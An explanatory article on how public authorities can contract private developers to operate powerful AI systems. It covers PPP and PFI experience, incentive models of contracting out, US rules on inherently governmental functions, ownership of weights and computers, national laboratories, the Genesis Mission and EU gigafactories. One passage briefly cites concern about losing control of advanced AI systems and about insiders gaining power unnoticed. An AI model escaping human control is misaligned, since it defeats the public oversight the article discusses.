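# Contracting private developers to run powerful AI systems for the public

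## What contracting out an AI system involves

Contracting out an AI system means that a public body (the contracting authority) pays a private developer (the contractor) to operate and maintain the system for public purposes for a set number of years. The authority decides what it wants and answers for the service. Governments have long used such contracts for hospitals, prisons, roads and waste plants, and their lawyers have developed clauses meant to keep private operators working in the public interest. How well those clauses work for AI depends largely on what the contractor holds and what the authority could do without the contractor.

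What counts as a "powerful" AI system changes quickly. In late 2026 the word describes systems that carry out long stretches of skilled work with little supervision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it added to its software in May. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) put the share at Google in 2024 at somewhat more than a quarter, though the two figures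 are only roughly comparable. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on governing such models was under consideration when the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in mid-May.

### The parts of a running system

Stix and colleagues define an AI system broadly, to include the model's weights and architecture as well as the prompts and databases that feed it, because these strongly affect what the system can do. A contract has to cover more than this because the authority is paying for something that works every day, and six parts of it are important.

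| Part | What it is | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the model; whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it | The contractor, or the authority if it receives a copy |
| Computers | Data centres with specialised chips, electricity and network links | The contractor, the authority, or a cloud company that rents them out |
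| Serving software | Programs that take in requests, run the model and return answers | The contractor or the authority |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Filters, limits on the tools the system may use, logs, and people who read the logs | Either side, or each a share |
| Update process | The data, code, tests and computing power with which the developer makes new versions | In practice the contractor |
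| Staff | Engineers, security specialists and support teams | Mostly the contractor, though the authority needs some of its own |

When an official asks the system to check a claim against the rules, the serving software adds standing instructions and any relevant documents to the question, then passes the text to the computers, which run it through the weights. Safeguards screen the question and the answer, and a log records both. Some months later the update process produces a new set of weights. The staff decide when to switch to them, and after the switch the same question may get a different answer.

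A contractor may hold all six parts, leaving the authority with little more than a network connection and a contract. At the other extreme, the authority owns the weights and the computers, and the contractor supplies the people. This is roughly the government-owned, contractor-operated model that the US government uses for some of its laboratories. The World Bank's *What is a PPP*, a chapter of its reference guide on public contracts with private operators, treats legal ownership of an asset as secondary to who has the economic right to exploit it. For an AI system, it may also matter who can change it. An authority that has its own copy of the weights but no access to the update process has a working system that falls further behind with each new release.

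A model's weights alone do not determine how an AI system behaves. Stix and colleagues point out that the system a developer uses internally may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the version it sells. A contract that specifies only the model therefore leaves much of the service undefined.

### Other ways of dealing with a developer

A government can also buy a finished product. In construction, this is called a turnkey contract. A firm builds to a required result and then hands the project over. The World Bank notes that such contracts give the builder no long-term reason to care about performance, because someone else handles maintenance and operation. The same is true when a ministry buys a copy of a model and runs it with its own staff. If the ministry contracts out operation instead, the contractor remains responsible for the system's performance after delivery.

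Regulation applies to a developer whether or not the state is its customer, and it doesn't provide the state with a service. The Cairo Review gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to place requirements on the developers of powerful models. A contract binds one firm, which has agreed to its terms, until the contract expires.

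Holding shares in a company is also different from contracting with it. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the United States government has become the largest shareholder of the chip maker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that the government hold 5% of each leading AI developer. A 5% shareholder can share in the profits and perhaps vote, but isn't entitled to a service or a say in how one is run. If the government is also a customer, its interests conflict, because each deduction it makes from the contractor's fee slightly lowers the value of its own shares.

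Under nationalisation the state takes over the firm, including its staff, weights and update process, so there is no outside contractor to bargain with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists nationalising developers, starting a separate government project and forming a public-private partnership as alternatives. In practice these options overlap. According to the Cairo Review, the United States has stopped short of total nationalisation but is moving along a "soft-nationalization path", on which the state gradually gains influence over private firms. A large operating contract can be one step on that path.

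### Public-private partnerships and the Private Finance Initiative

Most experience with long operating contracts comes from public-private partnerships (PPPs). NISTA (2026), the British government's infrastructure authority, says in its guidance for contract managers that no single definition of a PPP is generally accepted, and uses the World Bank's. The World Bank defines a PPP as a long-term contract for a public asset or service in which the private party carries significant risk and management responsibility, and its pay depends on performance. Lux, Steinki and Ivanov (2026), in *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, place PPPs between ordinary procurement, where the government buys an asset and then manages it, and privatisation, where the government gives up the service.

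For example, a council may want a new school without paying for it all at once. Investors set up a company solely for this contract. The company borrows most of the money, typically 75 to 90%, from banks or bondholders, and hires a builder and a maintenance firm. The council pays nothing until the school opens, then pays a monthly fee that covers building costs, interest, repairs and services. The contract specifies results and leaves the method to the company. It requires classrooms to be at a certain temperature, for instance, but does not mention boilers. If the heating fails and a classroom is unusable, the council deducts money from that month's fee. After 25 or 30 years, the contract ends and the council takes the school back.

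The argument for tying these jobs together is that a firm which must maintain a building for decades has a reason to build it well. Lux and colleagues accept this, provided the authority can specify, measure and enforce quality. Otherwise the firm works towards whatever the contract measures. They find that PPPs for maintaining hospital buildings have done reasonably well in Britain, Canada and Turkey, while PPPs that extend to treating patients have a more uneven record, because clinical quality is harder to specify. An AI service involves both kinds of quality. Outages are easy to time, but judging whether the system gave sound advice on a difficult case is more like judging clinical quality.

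Contracts also differ in who pays. On a toll road the users pay, so the operator loses revenue if they stay away. Lux and colleagues report that traffic on two of the toll motorways around Madrid reached only 16% of the forecast, and the failure of several operators led to a government bailout of more than €5 billion. The alternative is an availability payment, a regular fee that the government pays in full as long as the service is available and up to standard, however many people use it. An AI system for officials will usually be paid for this way, since the ministry is the only customer under the contract.

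The best-documented PPP programme is Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which began in 1992. Ministers wanted to avoid the delays and cost overruns of ordinary public building projects, and many departments lacked the staff to manage large ones. Ministers also wanted to invest without adding to recorded public debt. The parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Government’s use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) describes that last motive as a key driver of decisions, at the expense of value for money. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) reports that over 700 contracts were in operation by January 2018, with a capital value of around £60 billion and £199 billion of charges still to come. The charges exceed the capital value partly because they also pay for decades of maintenance and services, but they still commit public money far in advance.

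The government announced later in 2018 that it would sign no more PFI or PF2 contracts. According to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Private Finance Initiative and Private Finance 2 projects* (2023), the model was inflexible, too complex and a serious fiscal risk. *The Latest PFI and PF2 Projects Data* (Couldrey and Patel, 2026) summarises official figures showing that, at 31 March 2025, 654 contracts were still in operation, £10.7 billion had been paid over the preceding year and £128 billion was still due. Schools and hospitals dominate, and only three of the 694 projects that the Infrastructure and Projects Authority counted in 2021 were for information technology and communications. The British record therefore provides much less evidence about software than about buildings.

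### An invented ministry

In a hypothetical contract, a ministry hires a developer to run an AI system for five years at $10 million a month. Of that, $9 million covers the developer's costs and $1 million is profit. Over the five years, the ministry pays $600 million, and the developer keeps $60 million as profit if all goes well.

Under the World Bank's classification, this is closer to a management contract than to a PPP. Most PPPs last 20 to 30 years, while management contracts last three to five and involve no large private investment in the public asset. The contractor's incentives then come mainly from payments and penalties. The ministry's developer also differs from the school's company, which exists only to carry out its contract and whose lenders watch it closely because the fee repays their loans. NISTA warns that this financial discipline falls away once the company has cleared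 its main debts. The developer has other customers and products, and no bank has to monitor this contract, so quite possibly nobody will check how it is going if the ministry does not.

### What the contract has to protect

The public interest in such a contract comes down to six constraints on how the contractor, and sometimes the authority, may behave.

Safety means that the system does not cause serious harm through misuse, failure or its own actions. In earlier PPPs, safety concerns included fire doors and bridge loads. Stix and colleagues worry instead that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, or that those with privileged access to one could gain power unnoticed. They write about systems that developers use internally, but a contractor's engineers may well have similar access to a ministry's system.

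Lawful use requires that officials not use the system for purposes the law forbids and that the contractor not take the ministry's data for itself. The two sides can still disagree about uses that are legal but that the contractor objects to, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to give up one of its founding principles on how its AI could be used.

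Continuity means that the service keeps running when the contractor fails, quarrels or leaves. NISTA's *PFI Centre of Excellence* tells public bodies that PFI protects them by transferring delivery, cost and performance risk to the private sector. The Public Accounts Committee is rightly more sceptical. When Carillion, a large British contractor, collapsed in 2018, problems it had been paid to manage returned to the public sector. Payment deductions are useless against a bankrupt firm, so authorities also ask for a step-in right, which lets them take over the service temporarily. Continuity can also conflict with safety, because an urgent update that disables a risky function may stop a service that people depend on.

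Fair access means that people with the same entitlement get the same quality of service. Where users pay, governments sometimes subsidize the operator so that it can serve poorer customers at a capped price. With an AI system, uneven quality is more likely to be the problem than price. Service may be worse in a minority language, for instance, or for unusual cases that cost more to handle. Lux and colleagues observe that an operator has an incentive to save money at its users' expense when they have no alternative. People claiming a benefit are in this position because they cannot take the claim to another ministry.

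An authority judges value for money by comparing what it pays and receives with what it would have paid and received by another route. This comparison is hard to make even when there are many past contracts. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) cites the OECD, which found that public-private partnerships usually finish on time and on budget but found no evidence that private finance delivers better infrastructure. The Public Accounts Committee complained that, after more than 25 years of Private Finance Initiative contracts, no one had comprehensively evaluated the British financing models. A ministry hiring an AI developer has even less to compare its price with.

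Public accountability means that somebody in government can explain what the system did and answer for it. NISTA states that the authority remains responsible for a public service after a contractor takes over delivery. The authority needs information to do this, and under PFI much of it was supposed to come from contractors monitoring their own performance and reporting their own failures. According to the Public Accounts Committee, this rarely happened. The National Audit Office now asks, as a minimum, that public bodies have access to the data they need to check compliance, and it warns that authorities without qualified staff scrutinise poorly. For an AI system, that data includes the logs, which in many arrangements are stored on the contractor's computers.

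## Deciding whether to contract out

Before asking for bids, the authority has to decide which tasks an outside developer should run. It can ask the same four questions about each task. Does the law reserve the task for officials? If the contractor let quality slip to save money, could the authority prove it? How much would the service gain from improvements that nobody can specify yet? What could the authority's own staff do instead? If the law reserves the task for officials, the authority cannot contract it out. Otherwise, some answers often favor contracting out while others do not, and the authority needs a way to weigh them.

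### Cutting costs at the public's expense

The standard tool for this decision comes from an economics paper, *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which asks when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should pay a private firm. No contract can cover everything, because some aspects of quality are too hard to describe and some situations are unforeseen. Whoever controls the facility decides what to do when the contract doesn't specify, a power that economists call residual control rights. A contractor has this power, while a public manager has to ask the government. A firm that runs a state-owned prison for a few years counts as having control during those years, so a ministry would not avoid this problem just by owning the computers.

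In the model, whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Both sides can see the damage, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract cannot penalise it. Society does best if the cutting continues until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the value of the lost quality (c′(e) − b′(e) = 1). The contractor keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1, because it keeps the savings and the public bears the damage.

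A public manager stops looking for new ideas too early. The manager needs the government's approval for any change, so the two bargain over the gain. Because the government could replace the manager and still use part of the idea, they split equally only the share of the gain, λ, that depends on keeping the manager. The manager therefore works until (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1, where e is effort and c(e) − b(e) is the gain. λ is 1 if nobody else could carry out the idea, and as it approaches zero the manager has hardly any reason to look for one.

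Suppose the hypothetical ministry's contractor looks for cheaper ways to run the AI system. It might send difficult cases to a smaller model, or have its engineers read fewer of the logs. With all amounts in $ millions, effort e saves 4√e and reduces quality by an amount worth 3√e to the public.

| Who chooses the effort | Effort | Savings | Lost quality | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
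| Public manager whom nobody can replace | 0.06 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.19 |
| Someone who weighs all gains and losses | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

The contractor spends $4 million to save $8 million and keeps the $4 million difference. The public loses $6 million, so together they are $2 million worse off than if nobody had changed the system. The ministry may anticipate this and negotiate a lower fee, but that only changes who bears the loss. The example simplifies the paper by having the damage from each extra unit of effort taper off, whereas Hart and colleagues assume that each unit does at least as much damage as the one before.

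In this example, the public loses 75 cents of quality for every dollar saved. If we consider cost cutting alone, the contractor would produce a better result than the irreplaceable public manager only if that loss were below about 33 cents.

Hart and colleagues applied the model to American prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In a comparison by the state of Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons. This is weak evidence because it covers only three prisons, and the state, which rated all three highly, thought they might report injuries differently.

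Esmor won the contract to run a detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed cheap staff, then hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. The contract allowed this, but Esmor also skimped on the training the contract required, and the immigration service failed to enforce the terms. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Better drafting might have ruled out such hires, but the training requirement was useless without an authority willing to enforce it.

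### When a contractor does better

The model also favors contracting out in one respect, because a contractor puts more effort into improving the service than a replaceable public manager does. Effort i on improvements adds β(i) to the service's value, after costs. The contractor can't charge for an improvement outside the contract unless the government agrees to buy it, so the two split the gain and the contractor works until ½β′(i) = 1. This is less effort than is best for society, but a replaceable public manager does even less because the manager's share is only λ/2.

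Suppose that effort i improves the ministry's service by 8√i. The contractor expects to receive half of this, so it spends 4 and adds 16, for a net gain of 12. A public manager with λ at one half expects a quarter, so the manager spends 1 and adds 8, for a net gain of 7. Including the effects of cost cutting, the net gain is about 10 with the contractor and 7.1 with the public manager, even though the contractor cuts quality where it can. If nobody could replace the manager, the ministry would do better to keep the work in-house, with a net gain of 12.2 compared with about 10 from the contractor.

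Hart and colleagues prove that contracting out is better when cost cutting does little damage to quality, or when there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives. In-house provision is clearly better only if the damage cancels out most of the savings. Quality improvements must also be unimportant, or public employees must have nearly as much reason as a contractor to pursue them. Between these cases, the answer depends on the size of each effect. In this model, costs are always lower with a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower.

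Refuse collection suits a contractor because its quality can't fall very far. Hart and colleagues think weapons production does too, since a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is extremely valuable. They would keep maximum-security prisons public because a contract can't easily specify when a guard may use force. They would also keep foreign policy public. A state that hired a firm to conduct its diplomacy could not list every change of policy in advance, and would have to pay the firm again for each one.

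Contracting out a powerful AI system resembles contracting out both weapons and diplomacy. As with weapons, improvement matters a great deal, and a ministry's staff cannot train a leading model however motivated they are, so comparing the developer with a capable public manager is partly hypothetical. As with diplomacy, the ministry may want to change the system's purpose halfway through the contract, and the developer may refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. It is probably sensible to divide the work. Translating documents or checking forms against published rules is closer to the weapons case, because officials can test a sample of the output. Advising on sensitive cases is closer to the prison guard's use of force. So is watching the system for dangerous behaviour, where a contractor could underspend for years before anyone noticed.

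The model leaves out several relevant factors, including any gain from having one firm both build and operate a system. It also assumes that once work begins, neither side can deal with anyone else. An AI developer has many other customers, which gives it a reputation to protect but also makes it easier to leave the contract. Under ideal competition, private firms have exactly the right incentives because users can judge quality and switch suppliers. People claiming a benefit can rarely do either of these things. The ministry can switch suppliers for them, but Hart and colleagues point out that a government could also replace a bad public manager.

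The basic version of their argument also assumes an honest government. A corrupt politician has a reason to contract out, because a firm will pay a bribe for a secure contract, while a public manager can be replaced and has no such security to pay for. But a politician who rewards supporters with public jobs has a reason to keep the work in-house.

### Work that officials must do themselves

In the United States, *Subpart 7.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions". A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The regulation's examples include conducting criminal investigations, commanding military forces, deciding agency policy, interviewing job applicants and awarding contracts. A second list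 covers support work that is normally open to contractors but can come close to being inherently governmental, such as giving officials legal advice or evaluating the technical side of bids.

Before the agency invites bids, a responsible official must state in writing that none of the contracted functions is inherently governmental. The official must pay particular attention to how far the contractor's work would restrict the discretion and accountability of the people who use it.

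The government is rewriting the regulation but has so far kept the ban. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows mostly stylistic changes in this subpart and retains the ban, the lists and the written statement. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies responsible for the regulation, has since included Part 7 in its formal rulemaking. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), comments were due by 23 July 2026, and the proposals give no date for final rules.

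The lists don't mention AI, so an agency has to work out how they apply when a contractor's system does part of an official's job. Under federal guidance from 2011, a contractor may exercise discretion that commits the government to one of several courses of action only if existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials provide real oversight, with final approval where necessary. How much this rule restricts an AI system depends on whether the system drafts, recommends or decides.

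It is usually acceptable to contract out drafting, since an official can rewrite the text or throw it away. But the regulation reserves for government officials the drafting of testimony to Congress, replies to congressional letters and responses to audit reports. The regulation was written with human contractors in mind, and it is unclear whether a letter counts as the contractor's draft when an official types the request and a contractor-run system writes the words. A cautious agency would keep such documents out of the contract.

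It is harder to decide whether to contract out AI systems that make recommendations. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command notice telling bidders that it might use AI to summarise their proposals, check them against its requirements, and point out strengths and weaknesses. Only government staff would make the final judgements. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) accepts that such tools could save time but warns against treating the choice of a supplier as document processing. The worry is reasonable, because listing a bid's weaknesses is already a large part of evaluating it. There is more reason to worry if the system's developer is one of the bidders.

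Under the 2011 guidance, a contractor is too involved when its work is so close to the final product that it effectively makes the official's decision. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be plenty of time for a change of address, but with a disputed disability claim the official would be approving a decision that the contractor's system had already made.

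If the system decides by itself, whether to contract it out depends on whether the decision requires judgement. Calculating a payment from a fixed table does not, but assessing whether a claimant's account is credible does, and the definition of an inherently governmental function expressly covers value judgements about entitlements. The guidance also suggests that government employees may have to do the work when officials can neither foresee the situations that will arise nor review each decision in time. Its example is armed security in a volatile area, but a system that responds to cyberattacks within seconds raises the same difficulty.

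A task that passes the test may still be critical, meaning the agency needs it to control its own operations. The agency then has to keep enough skilled employees to oversee the contractor, and to continue the work with its own resources or another firm if the contractor defaults. This could be the hardest part of the rule to meet for an AI system, because developers most want to hire the people who are able to judge their work.

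These are American rules, and an authority elsewhere has to check its own law. The distinction between supporting a decision and making one is still useful where no statute requires it, because someone in government will have to explain the decision afterwards.

### Rival proposals

For the most powerful systems, the debate covers what arrangement a whole country, or several, should adopt, as well as what single ministries should do. The proposals differ mainly on how much to trust private firms and how much to spend to avoid depending on them.

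Soft nationalisation appeals to officials who want security and priority access without taking over the companies. It leaves investors and staff in place. Public control builds up through many separate rules and contracts, so it may be hard to say who is responsible overall.

Supporters of a centralised state project want much firmer control. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of a 2025 forecasting workshop, cites two prominent examples. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that year that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought that private companies could not protect such a system from foreign spies and that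 it needed a proper chain of command. The main objection is that rival states would start their own projects in response. A centralised project might also rely heavily on contractors, as weapons programmes do.

In an allied public-private partnership, friendly governments would share the cost and control of a system that private firms build or run. This would appeal to smaller countries because they would not depend on one government's goodwill. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a precedent. Member countries held shares through their governments or telephone operators, and Comsat, a private American company, managed the satellites. Comsat also cast the American vote, which was initially a majority, so the main contractor had great influence over its customer. The main contractor in an AI partnership with one dominant member could easily gain similar influence.

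Advocates of publicly owned AI, such as the security researcher Bruce Schneier, want governments to build models themselves so that people have an alternative to systems run for profit. In 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model built on this principle. Public ownership removes a contractor's incentive to save money in ways that harm the public. Its weakness is that governments have less capacity to build advanced models. Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, and four of the workshop's eleven participants considered American government laboratories far behind companies in computing power and especially in staff.

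The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed open global investment, in which private companies would keep developing advanced AI under government rules and people anywhere could buy shares in them. He argues that this would spread the gains more widely than a national project and would need few new institutions, because company law and property rights already exist. People without savings would benefit only if someone bought shares for them. A ministry that wanted to use the companies' systems would still need a contract.

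### What forecasters expect

The workshop's organisers tried to estimate which arrangement the United States would choose. They brought six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy together online for three hours. The participants wrote down their own probabilities and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. They also received data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged. This method, the IDEA protocol, does not require the group to agree.

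Participants in a forecasting study were told to assume that the first AI system to make leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms would appear in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would develop it. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with forecasters at 28% and policy experts at 40%. Participants divided this probability among five forms of government-led project.

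| Form of government-led project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Avoids picking a winner | Rival firms may work together badly |
| Single private contractor | 9% | Firms want funding and legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Could hire staff from private firms | Too far behind the industry |
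| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A disaster might demand fast action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one firm | 3% | A military rival might pull ahead | Firms are already trying to build the system |

These numbers are rough, and they come from eleven people, too few to settle the question when other estimates differ so much. The average 90% interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion did little to narrow it. Governments led 78% of past megaprojects but only 23% of earlier AI developments, and a simple equal weighting of all five categories of innovation produced a higher figure, 59%. The public forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast of 13% on a related question about transformative AI.

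The 9% for a single contractor covers only cases where a firm agrees to develop the system for the government from the start of training. It excludes cases where a ministry hires a developer to run a model the developer has already trained, or where a government buys a finished system. Three participants thought the United States was more likely to acquire the system after somebody else had built it, once its strategic importance was clear. The government would then be negotiating with a developer that already had a working system and perhaps other buyers.

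## Choosing who owns the model and the computers

An authority that hires a developer must also decide who will own the model, the computers and the building that houses them. Hart (2003) points out in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* that ownership matters only because contracts leave gaps for the owner to fill. Suppose the contract doesn't specify where the system runs, and the developer wants to move it to a cheaper data centre abroad. The authority can refuse if it owns the computers, but otherwise it can only complain or pay the developer to stay.

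### Four ways to divide ownership

In the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model, the contractor supplies only managers and staff. When the contractor owns and operates the system, the state buys only a service, as most customers of AI companies do. Under a concession, the contractor holds the assets during the contract and transfers them to the state at the end, as with many toll roads. In a jointly funded facility, governments and firms share the cost and agree on what each receives. The table gives a plausible division for an AI system, but the parties can negotiate a different one.

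| | GOCO | Contractor owns and operates | Concession with transfer | Jointly funded facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | State owns them or holds a licensed copy | Contractor | Contractor, then the state receives a copy | Whoever trains the model, unless the partners agree to share it |
| Computers | State | Contractor or its cloud supplier | Contractor, then the state | The partners in proportion to their money, or the operating firm |
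| Site | State | Contractor or its cloud supplier | Contractor, then the state | The host organisation |
| Improvements | Depends on the contract; the state needs at least the right to use and change them | Contractor | Contractor, then the state if the contract lists them | Depends on the agreement |
| Right to sell the same model elsewhere | Developer, unless the state pays for exclusivity | Contractor | Contractor, often even after the transfer | Whoever trains the model |

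Developers will probably fight hardest to keep the right to sell a model to other customers, because they spread the cost of training it over all their customers. If a model cost $2 billion to train and the ministry were its only customer, the ministry's $600 million in fees would cover less than a third of the training cost, even if the model cost nothing to run. A ministry seldom needs exclusivity as long as it can keep using its copy. The exception is a version trained on secret or personal records, which nobody else should have.

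Concessions work best for assets that last. A motorway is still useful after 30 years, but computers bought for $200 million would be worth about $34 million after five years if they lost 30% of their value each year. Model weights also age quickly. If a ministry took over a five-year-old model in late 2026, the model would predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A transfer clause is therefore worth little unless it covers the latest version of the model and the software that runs it.

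Ownership can also pass in the other direction, from the funder to the host. According to EU Reporter, the EU pays up to half the purchase price and up to half the operating costs of AI supercomputers under its scheme. The organisation that hosts a machine can become its owner five years after the machine passes an acceptance test.

### The American national laboratories

The best-known government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facilities are the US national laboratories. In 1943, the government asked the University of California to run a laboratory at Los Alamos where Manhattan Project scientists would design an atomic bomb. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the managers and employees. The Energy Department now uses this arrangement at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. It sets the missions and pays the costs plus a fee, while the operator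 hires the staff and organises the work. Because the scientists work for the operator, civil service pay rules don't apply to them, and they are somewhat protected from political pressure.

A government that owns a laboratory doesn't automatically own what its scientists invent. Under American law, a university or other non-profit operator can usually take ownership of inventions made there, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. An authority that used the same government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement for AI would have to settle separately who owns improvements to the system.

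The government can replace a laboratory's operator without moving the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, when a company it had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and others took over. In 2018 the contract went to Triad, which the university runs with Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, has passed from AT&T to Lockheed Martin and then to Honeywell. The new operator brings its own senior managers and offers jobs to most of the existing staff, who keep working with the same equipment and classified information.

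Changing operators would be harder with an AI system. Los Alamos's weapons experts work at the laboratory, whereas the people who understand a commercial model work at the developer's headquarters, on products for all its customers, and would have no reason to join a new operator. To make a change possible, the ministry could require the developer to keep a dedicated team at the site and to let a successor hire its members. Even then, the team could keep the current model running but probably couldn't produce the next one.

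Oversight also costs money, because the government needs its own experts to set the tasks and judge the results. If the hypothetical ministry employed 20 specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, it would spend $6 million a year, or 5% of what it pays the developer. Oversight can also slow the work down. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recounts that the Energy Department tightened its supervision after concerns about how it managed its laboratories, then faced complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility. The paper cites a panel of experts who advised the government to set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. That advice suits research better than an operational AI system, where some methods are a safety risk.

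### Federally funded research centres

A federally funded research and development centre is an organisation that has a long-term relationship with one government agency, its sponsor, and no commercial interest in the advice it gives. The term describes that relationship, not who owns the facility. Los Alamos is such a centre and is also government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO), while other centres work from their operator's own premises.

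To create a centre, an agency has to show that existing organisations can't meet its needs and that it has enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The Commerce Department gave its first notice of a cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and took until September 2014 to sign a contract with MITRE, a non-profit company, to run it. Leading AI developers may release several new models in 17 months.

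The main attraction of a research centre is that it can recruit more easily than the civil service, because it can pay more and offer the freedom to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists, people who have just finished a PhD often earn twice the federal pay cap when they join an AI company, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. The Federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a centre that would test AI models, including foreign ones, for security risks and help write technical standards. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation uses the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million, as a guide to the size of a full version.

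Such a centre is more useful to an authority contracting out an AI system as an evaluator than as the contractor. A company can run a research centre through a separate unit, as Honeywell does at Sandia, but a developer that ran the centre judging its own model would have a conflict of interest.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is combining its GOCO laboratories with privately owned computers and models. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to link the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems in one platform for scientific research. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) reports that by May the department had agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines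 itself, and that the department was making deals with companies without "a long process". Skipping that process is faster, but may leave officials less time to compare offers and negotiate over what the department will own.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, AMD is a partner in two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery. Gina Tourassi, who leads the laboratory's computing research, told GovCIO Media that Oak Ridge is leasing Lux instead of buying it, and called the arrangement "a true co-investment model". Somebody else owns the machine, but it stands on a government site and employees of the laboratory's contractor run it. The laboratory also provides the data, space, power and cooling. Leasing makes sense for equipment that loses value quickly, but the Department of Energy's position when the lease ends depends on whether it can buy the machine or renew the lease.

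Nvidia is helping Argonne National Laboratory to build two more supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, described them as a resource that the department has for advancing science. That could mean that the department owns the machines, leases them or has a reserved share of their computing time. Each arrangement would give the department different rights if a private partner later wanted the machines for its own work.

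The companies have since promised more. On 8 October, the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The total is about 15 times the $159 million that the Department of Energy announced the same day for 12 research projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

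A dollar of credit is worth less than a dollar of cash, because it can be spent only with the company that issued it and probably costs that company less than a dollar to honour. Credits pay for use and don't normally give the user any computers or model weights, so the companies own and operate the systems for this part of the Genesis Mission. If scientists build their methods around one company's model, the department may have to start paying for it when the credits run out or redo the work with another model.

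### The European AI gigafactories

The European Union is trying joint funding on a larger scale. Private consortia would build and operate AI gigafactories with public support. These are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital policy group, cites the European Commission's estimate that each will need at least €4–5 billion.

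*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU either pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy access time worth the same amount. One or more member states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium pays the rest of the investment and all the operating costs.

Suppose the equipment costs €1 billion and the EU contributes the full €170 million. If this is a capital contribution, EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, owns 17% of the equipment for at least five years. It may then transfer its share to the consortium in return for access time equal to the share's remaining value. If the equipment has lost 80% of its value by then, the EU receives €34 million of extra computing. If the EU instead buys access time from the start, it gets the computing it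 paid for but never owns any of the equipment.

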